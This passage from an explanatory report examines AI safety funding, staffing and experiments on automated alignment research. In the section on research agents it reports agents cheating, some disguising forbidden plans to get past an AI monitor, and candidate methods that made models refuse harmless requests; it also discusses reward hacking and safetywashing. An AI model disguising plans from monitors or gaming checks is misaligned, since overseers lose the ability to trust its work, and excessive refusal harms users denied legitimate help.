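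Tech Trenches also suspects a commercial motive behind the legal proposal. A company that has just raised $81 billion can handle government tests, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. The rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so they would spare most small companies but still burden a challenger just as it became a serious competitor. Even if Anthropic's motive is partly commercial, the rules could still make development safer.

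Enforcing the voluntary version is harder. Anthropic decides which projects count as capability research, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say in his essay who will check that the company keeps to the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. Evaluators working inside the company could do both. Anthropic began working with such evaluators after Amodei promised them roughly the access of an employee in his September essay, but Zvi says developers have not fully kept that promise, partly to protect their trade secrets.

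## Money, staff and compute outside the developers

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, so it needed other funding to pay its staff. Philanthropies and governments fund much of the safety work outside the developers. Their announcements mix pledges, multi-year commitments and annual budgets, which makes total funding look larger than it is.

### Pledges, commitments and budgets

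Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026, it committed $352 million.

Some of these commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. If grantees spent half of each commitment in the year they received it and half in the next, Coefficient Giving's money would have paid for about $260 million of work in 2025 and $680 million in 2026.

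The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience". OpenAI says the foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in four areas, including AI resilience, but does not say how it will divide the money. An equal split of $1 billion would give resilience $250 million, and some of that might not pay for safety research. The foundation's early grants were for other purposes. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community organisations and a second wave of $9.5 million. In 2024 the non-profit gave out only $7.6 million, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

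The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The fund began in 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million ($36.3 million by GovConExec's conversion), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute says it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, an average of about £450,000 each. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes a separate programme that gives 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

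The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The $10 million is therefore a ceiling, although a letter from House members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), describes it as an allocation.

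*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists CAISI's current funding as $11 million and its request for fiscal 2027 as $28 million. Congress had not approved the increase as of June 2026. The House's draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, so extra money for CAISI would probably mean less for other research. A draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

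The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has a smaller AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial funding.

The last column of the table converts these sums into rough annual amounts for safety work in 2026, assuming that recipients of British grants spend them over one to two years and that the industry fund lasts about three years.

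| Funder | Headline sum | Type of sum | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Commitments made in 2026 | $680 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Plan for one year, covering four areas | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round of grants | $18–36 million |
| CAISI | $11 million | Annual budget | $11 million |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Initial funding from 2023 | $3 million |

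Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the total is a little over $700 million, nearly all of it from one philanthropy. Counting other donors and the British institute's own running costs would raise the total.

### Comparing outsiders with developers

In a much-simplified comparison, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) put the 2025 spending of 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". At $133 million a day, the developers would spend $48.5 billion a year. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, or about $35 million a day, so it took nearly four days to spend what the safety organisations spent in a year.

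The claim could still be true of several developers combined. A description of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) says leading laboratories "collectively" spend more in a day than outside safety organisations budget for a year. But Air Street Press's summary does not list the laboratories or specify whether their spending includes new data centres.

Including data centres would make the contrast with safety groups' budgets far greater but less fair. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts planned capital spending by four American cloud companies at about $733 billion for the year, or $2 billion a day. Much of that equipment will serve ordinary cloud customers, and it will last for years, whereas a safety group's annual budget mostly pays for work done that year.

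In 2025, the 11 safety groups' budgets came to about 1.1 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses, and the $260 million of work that Coefficient Giving may have funded came to about 2.1 percent. The two figures may overlap, because some of the groups could have received Coefficient Giving's money. On the same assumptions, the work funded by Coefficient Giving grows 2.6-fold in 2026, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If Anthropic's other costs grow as fast, the 2.1 percent will fall to about 1.3 percent.

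Outsiders' spending looks much larger compared with developers' safety work alone. Anthropic's safety research used very roughly $350 million of compute in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would use $700 million over a full year, close to the outsiders' total in the table. Anthropic's figure leaves out salaries, which the outsiders' total includes.

### How many people work on safety

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. About 90 of the technical researchers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and roughly 530 worked outside the main developers.

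These numbers come from a search for relevant organisations and rough estimates of their staff, so they could be wrong by hundreds. The search missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at 18. But the list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and a member of a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff should count. The omissions are probably larger than the overcounts.

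The technical workforce has grown by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, it would have a net gain of around 130 people in the next year. Some of them come through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. These programmes can produce more graduates than the net gain, since some graduates take jobs at developers or leave the field.

Money has grown much faster than the workforce. Growing at 21 percent a year, the number of technical researchers would rise by 46 percent between 2024 and 2026, while Coefficient Giving's commitments would rise sixfold. Commitments per researcher would about quadruple.

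The 2025 count lists about 25 people at Epoch AI, and Coefficient Giving says the organisation is roughly tripling its capacity. If that means 75 people, its grant of $22.7 million a year comes to about $300,000 per person, including computing and other costs. At the same rate, Redwood's $35 million a year would pay for more than 110 people, but the count lists only 10 there. To spend all of that money, Redwood will have to hire many more people, buy a lot of compute or pay much higher salaries.

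Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. It does not give a figure for the pay gap between grantees and developers. Non-profits have no shares to offer, so they can match a developer's salary more easily than its full pay package.

### Chips, access and supervisors

Extra chips matter most to outsiders who run large experiments on models that anyone can download. The Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. That is about $6.7 million, or what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Split evenly among 60 projects, the full amount would give each about £83,000, enough for many small experiments but far too little to train a frontier model. Donors can relieve this shortage by renting more chips from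 cloud companies, though higher rental prices mean their money buys less.

Donors can't buy access to a model that a developer has not released. Donations could pay for the Claude usage that METR got for free, but its assessment also needed Anthropic's consent. Relying on a developer in this way may discourage an evaluator from criticizing it, even if nobody makes a threat, because the evaluator will probably want access again. In this case, access did not stop METR from publishing a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, that the company was moving about twice as fast as before.

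The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more developers were allowing external reviews, but that these were "far from independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wider variety of outside testers. Such grades give developers a reason to let evaluators in, but developers can still choose evaluators they expect to be lenient. A legal right of access could prevent this.

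Experienced people are the hardest input to increase. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its impact. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) noted that funders seemed to lack the capacity to vet projects and had too few large, worthwhile ones to support. Far more money has arrived since then, but there are still too few people to use and oversee it.

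Coefficient Giving has responded with larger grants and quicker decisions. It gave its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Giving out the same amount would take 800 decisions at $200,000 each, the usual maximum from one programme for individuals and new projects listed in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Quick decisions save scarce time but leave less time to find weaknesses in a plan, and one bad grant of $160 million would waste as much money as hundreds of bad small ones.

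Resolution also illustrates how few people can lead such work. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project. Resolution has more than four times as much money as the Alignment Project fund, but the institute has had to replace Irving or manage without him.

For the best-funded groups, experienced researchers are now probably scarcer than money. Groups that study the newest models also need access to them, which neither money nor staff can guarantee. Chips are the tightest limit for only a minority of projects. Individuals and new groups may still be short of money.

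### Whether to spend now or later

A donor can save money until AI models are more like the ones that could cause a catastrophe. By then, researchers will have a better idea of which dangers are real, and some work on today's models will be out of date. But there may also be too few researchers to use the money.

Suppose a field has 100 supervisors who can each train two newcomers a year, and every newcomer can supervise others after three years. The field adds 200 people a year for three years and 600 in the fourth, for a total of 1,200. If funding starts a year later, the field adds only 600 by the same date. In practice, some newcomers leave or never become supervisors, so the benefit of starting early is smaller, but money alone can't make up for a lost year of training.

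Cook and Corlouer study this choice with a model in which a single funder wants to maximise the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. The funder can save money, spend it on research or spend it on influence over AI developers. With research spending $x_R$, influence spending $x_I$ and a rate of return $r$, its money $M$ changes by

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

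The stock of useful research, $R$, changes by

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R$$

Research therefore loses about 3 percent of its value a year, and doubling a year's spending produces only 23 percent more research. This favours steady spending over a late rush. Ignoring any loss of value, $100 million a year for four years produces 2.6 times as much research as $400 million in one year. If the exponent is right, raising research spending from $351 million to $1 billion a year would produce only about 37 percent more research.

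Influence costs more as competition for developers' attention grows, and half of it disappears in less than three years. The funder's research and influence together determine its preparedness, $S$. If AGI arrives, it goes well with probability

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l(S - S_0)}}$$

where $l$ and $S_0$ describe how hard safety is. Plotted against preparedness, this probability forms an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness helps little at the bottom, a lot in the middle and little again at the top. The funder does not know when AGI will arrive, so it weighs the probability of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives then. It also discounts later success by 2 percent a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes.

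The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

If safety is hard and AGI is far off, early spending barely raises the chance of success, so a funder does better to save until it can afford to spend enough to raise that chance substantially. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save. In all nine cases, the recommended spending rate was higher than the community's actual rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3 percent. The best plan raised the chance of success by about 2 to 39 percent in relative terms, compared with spending a constant 4 percent.

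The recommended spending rates depend on about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In a later test that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 percent, and the best plan with a single change of rate was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The advice to spend faster than in 2022 still held, but the 35 percent rate applies only to a funder who is confident that AGI is near and safety is hard.

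An extension of the model suggests that expecting AGI too late is a worse mistake than expecting it too early. A funder that was almost certain AGI was further away improved its results by 40 percent when it learned that AGI was close and changed its plans. Correcting the opposite mistake improved results by 20 percent.

Cook and Corlouer also consider a last-minute warning that AGI is about to arrive. They assume that doubling spending at that point would add less than 4 percent to the research done. But late money might buy far more if AI systems could do most of the research. The basic model also leaves out research by anyone else and assumes that spending can't delay AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the donor gets some benefit from money left over after AGI arrives, which makes saving more attractive. The donor in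 that model decides only once a decade, so it can't help with a choice between 2026 and 2028.

Coefficient Giving argues for spending now because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects new donors and wants groups to be ready to use their money well. Its argument resembles Gan's case for early safety work inside a developer, except that outsiders must first build much of the workforce.

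### Adding to developers' spending or replacing it

A grant makes less difference if developers respond by cutting their own safety spending. If a donor gives $100 million and developers cut theirs by $30 million, total safety spending rises by only $70 million. Nobody can observe what developers would have spent without the grant, so the size of this effect is unknown.

How much outside money adds to safety work probably depends on the kind of work. If the work also has large benefits for developers beyond safety, a grant could pay for something they would have done anyway. Developers have much less reason to pay for critics, train researchers for other employers or publish methods that help every rival, so outside money is more likely to add something in those areas.

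Donors who fund new safety organisations may add researchers to the field or only move them out of developers. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find founders for such organisations, and it thinks many people at frontier companies could have more impact by leaving to start their own projects. When ten safety researchers leave a developer, the field gains ten people if the developer replaces them all from outside the field, and none if it replaces no one. The researchers who leave may have more freedom to criticise the company and share their results, but they lose access to its unreleased models and much of its compute.

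Developers also fund safety work outside their own companies. OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, and Anthropic contributes compute. If OpenAI took the money from its own safety budget, total safety spending did not change, but people outside the company now have a say in how to use it. Some support that looks independent therefore still depends on developers' willingness to keep providing it.

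### Donors who own part of the race

Some donors also become richer when AI companies do. The OpenAI Foundation held roughly $130 billion in OpenAI equity in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). A 1 percent change in that stake's value is $1.3 billion, more than the minimum the foundation plans to invest across all its programmes in a year. If the foundation funded people who want to slow AI development and they succeeded, its stake could lose far more value than the amount of the grant.

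Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could produce more donors of this kind, since employees and early investors can eventually sell their shares. If some of them gave money to METR, METR could truthfully say it took no payment from Anthropic while relying on wealth Anthropic had created. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares before giving and leaving the choice of grants to others.

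One advantage of holding the shares is that they will probably rise if AI progresses faster than expected, giving donors more money for safety work just when dangerous models are closer. But a serious accident could make that work more urgent and cause the shares to crash at the same time.

A concentrated fortune can disappear quickly. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had $32.3 billion available in 2022. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Under their model, a poorer funder should spend a smaller share of its money each year, so a crash would reduce grants by shrinking both the fund and the share spent.

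Government funding doesn't depend on AI companies' share prices, but governments have their own aims. Gates and Szakal say the requested increase in CAISI's funding would pay for testing AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and also for promoting American AI abroad and maintaining the country's dominance over foreign competitors.

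## Tests of what more compute buys for safety

Extra chips for safety research reduce risk only if researchers can use them to make models safer. Experiments that report both the resources used and the result offer some evidence on this. One of the most detailed, done at Anthropic in 2026, covers fixing faults that researchers already know how to measure, which is a narrow kind of safety work.

### Research agents that fix known faults

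In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten alignment failures to fix. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and making claims a source does not support. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

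Each team had five agents. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and waited for an AI monitor to approve its code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and shared the result with the other four agents. Teams worked for up to 48 hours and typically scored about 150 methods. The agents could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

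Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model's score rises from $b$ to $s$, the method has closed this fraction of the gap to a perfect score:

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues averaged the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. A method that closes 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43 percent overall, while one that closes 90, 90 and 0 percent scores zero.

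According to Anthropic's summary, the share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For every failure, the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke bad behaviour.

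All ten winning methods also lowered the model's score on a test of following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and refers only to well-characterized failures.

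### Agents against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

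Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas.

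On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the agents' figure is an average of their best results over several runs, while the human figure is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

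The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. One human idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour. In a fairer comparison, five people would each have 48 working hours to see their results and revise their methods, which would cost $36,000 at the same rate.

Those figures leave out the chips used to train and test the small models, but the experiment needed few of them. The agents proposed 1,601 methods for the ten failures, and half an hour of training for each comes to about 800 chip-hours. Anthropic's whole fleet could supply those chip-hours in under three seconds, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's compute at the end of 2025.

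For faults with good benchmarks, compute can therefore probably replace many hours of trial and error by skilled people. That would matter in a field with only about 600 technical researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment with research agents by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

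The agents may be better at applying ideas than at inventing them. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others, and both sets of runs did about equally well. But all the agents could draw on research papers. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on published work.

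### What people still had to do

People chose the failures and the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that it measured the intended behaviour. With four to six benchmarks per failure, that comes to about 2,000 to 3,000 items across all the failures.

These choices strongly affected the results. In one test, a team optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 percent on a related benchmark, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12 percent.

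Someone must also judge whether a good score was earned without cheating. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, though later models might not.

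Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then trust an unsafe model. More compute could make this worse by letting agents produce convincing studies faster than people can question them.

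### When checking is the bottleneck

If chips allow $c$ studies a week and reviewers can check ten, the number of checked studies is

$$\min(c, 10)$$

When reviewers can check ten studies a week, doubling compute to produce ten studies a week instead of five doubles the number checked. Doubling it again, to produce twenty, adds no checked studies, so another reviewer would then be worth more than another chip. The backlog of unchecked studies would grow by ten a week, reaching 520 after a year.

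Extra studies can still help if reviewers pick the ten most promising of the twenty, though they would have to choose partly by unchecked scores. AI reviewers could screen out the weakest half, but if the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the research agents, screening would save time but miss the most worrying errors. Clear documentation can also make each check quicker. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to explain its method in a short paper before training.

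Some experiments also take a long time. Five agents that try 150 methods get about 30 rounds of feedback, which fit into two days because each method trains quickly. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days. More chips would let the agents try more methods in each round, but the agents would still have to wait for a round to end before learning from it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

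### A week of searching

Chen and colleagues also ran longer searches on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents, each with eight H100 chips, spent seven days on each model trying to reduce ten failures at once. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with both the size of the improvements and the number of failures reduced.

| Time spent | Chip-hours used | Best score, smaller model | Best score, larger model |
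|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 192 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 2,304 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| About 3 days | About 7,000 | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 16,128 | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, 84 times as much compute roughly doubled the score, while on the larger one the last 112 attempts found nothing better. If learning rises with the square root of safety compute, as Gan assumes, 84 times as much compute should produce about nine times as much learning. The table cannot test that assumption, because a benchmark score does not measure accumulated safety knowledge, but it shows how quickly one search can stop finding improvements.

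The agents found methods that scored much higher, but some made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected the smaller model's top-scoring method, which scored 48.0, for this reason. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. A company that accepted such a method would incur a safety tax, because its model would look safer but be less useful to customers.

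Higher scores also do not always mean better behaviour in open-ended tests. In the main experiment on deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced that to 5.4, essentially all of the improvement, while the winning method scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat this levelling off as an open question.

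They also ran a test closer to a developer's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

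Anthropic says this was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same ten-failure audit used to score it, whereas a product's alignment training must address many other problems. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Tools for looking inside models

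Interpretability research can use far more compute. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that individual neurons in a model often respond to unrelated things, which makes their activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a meaning people can recognise.

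In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. According to Google DeepMind (2024), producing it took about 20 pebibytes of storage and about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The collection also covered a smaller model and parts of a larger one, so it took less than 15 percent as much compute as training all three.

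Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of such tools had limited this research outside industry. If 30 outside teams used the shared collection, the compute spent on it would be equivalent to half a percent of the 9-billion-parameter model's training compute per team. A developer can thus ease outsiders' shortage of chips by sharing tools it has already built.

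The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 and covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It took about 110 petabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2025), or nearly five times as much as the original.

Some of the new tools in *Gemma Scope 2* follow a computation across several layers of a model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note that the compute for such a tool would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, so covering four times as many layers would take 16 times as much compute. More efficient software cut this to roughly four times, but the multi-layer tools still took much more compute than the single-layer ones.

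It is less clear how much this compute improved safety. McDougall and colleagues say they are encouraged by the quality of the research that the first collection made possible, but they are judging their own tool. They hope the new tools will help people study harmful behaviours such as jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The tools reduce risk only if someone uses them to find a dangerous tendency, confirms it is real and then changes the model or decides not to release it.

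Human attention can be scarce here too. Some of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 contain about a million features. At one minute per feature, a person would need around 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years, to get through one dictionary. AI models can label features much faster, but then someone has to check the labels.

### When bigger models get better safety scores

A developer can sometimes raise a safety score by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks tracked general capability. It first combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, using the dimension along which the models differed most. For chat models, this dimension accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

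They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and 0 means no relationship. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks averaged 67.5 percent.

The table shows results for two benchmarks that measure whether a chat model gives answers people prefer. Developers often used these benchmarks to test alignment.

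| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

A company could therefore raise its score on either benchmark by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

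The 26 chat models, including Llama 3 and early versions of Gemma, are now old, and the sample is small. If all 26 had Chatbot Arena scores, a 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation would run from roughly 31 to 81 percent, so the true correlation could be low by the paper's own standard. A high correlation also does not show that a benchmark is useless. If more capable models are better at recognising dangerous requests, capability improves one kind of safety, although the same models could still do more damage when someone misuses them.

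Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids the main problem by comparing each model with itself before the extra training. For eight of the ten failures, the winning methods left scores on a broad knowledge test unchanged or higher, and for seven they did the same for scores on grade-school mathematics. These changes were small and instruction-following declined, so a general gain in capability is unlikely to explain the safety improvements.

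The research agents themselves could have a much larger spillover. A developer could replace their safety benchmark with a capability one and keep most of the system unchanged. Work that makes safety research cheaper may therefore speed up capability research too, especially if capability is easier to measure than safety.

### From a safety score to a lower risk of catastrophe

To convert a better score into a lower probability of catastrophe, one would need to know how much of the danger comes from the failures that the benchmarks measure, and how much of the improvement survives in real use. If these failures account for a fraction $q$ of the probability, a method closes a fraction $f$ of the gap, and a fraction $t$ of that improvement carries over, the probability falls by roughly

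$$q \times f \times t$$

in relative terms. With $q = 0.3$, $f = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, the fall is 12 percent, so a 20 percent chance of catastrophe becomes 17.6 percent. If the measured failures account for only 5 percent of the danger, the same method lowers the chance to just 19.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues measured $f$. They also ran tests on unseen benchmarks, larger models and invented conversations, which give some evidence about $t$, but they call these tests only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They did not estimate $q$, which could be small if the most dangerous failures are ones nobody has seen yet.

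The calculation also assumes that the developer does not change its plans. If the developer releases a more capable model months earlier because of a good score, the total risk could rise even though the model does better on all ten failures.

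## Expert judgements and proposed minimum shares

No experiment has measured how much a given amount of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, so anyone who proposes an amount must rely on judgement. Some proposals are percentages of a developer's research budget, while others are percentages of all its chips or of a country's total economic output.

### A third of research budgets or a quarter of all compute

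*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper has 25 authors, most of them AI researchers, and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Its broad list of safety work includes interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against misuse.

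Bengio and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve these problems on their own and that the problems have received little attention, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They do not derive the figure of one third, but describe it as comparable to funding for capabilities. A company that spent exactly a third on safety could still spend twice as much on capability research.

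A third of what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 would be about $2 billion. Very roughly $350 million went to safety research. The real gap is smaller, because Bengio and colleagues would count as safety some work that Anthropic does not label that way.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the American government require each frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of all its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise once the rules worked. A developer could also meet it by donating compute to non-profit safety groups.

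This rule is much stricter than requiring one third of research to go to safety. With 70 percent of compute reserved for customers, safety would receive 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or five sixths of all research compute. The plan is mainly a way to slow capability research while letting companies earn money, and the safety minimum puts some of the freed chips to good use. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute.

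Dean and Larsen prefer to cap capability research, for example at 15 percent of compute. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. A cap does not guarantee that the freed chips go to safety. In one of their illustrations, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research rises only from 4 to 11 percent.

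### What a lower risk is worth to society

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) looks at the whole economy instead of one company. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value preventing one death when they write safety rules.

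At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. American output is about $85,000 per person a year. If a ten-year programme removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth up to

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1}{\$85{,}000 \times 10} \approx 1.2\%$$

of output each year. This counts only people alive today. The cost can include lost output as well as money spent on research. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

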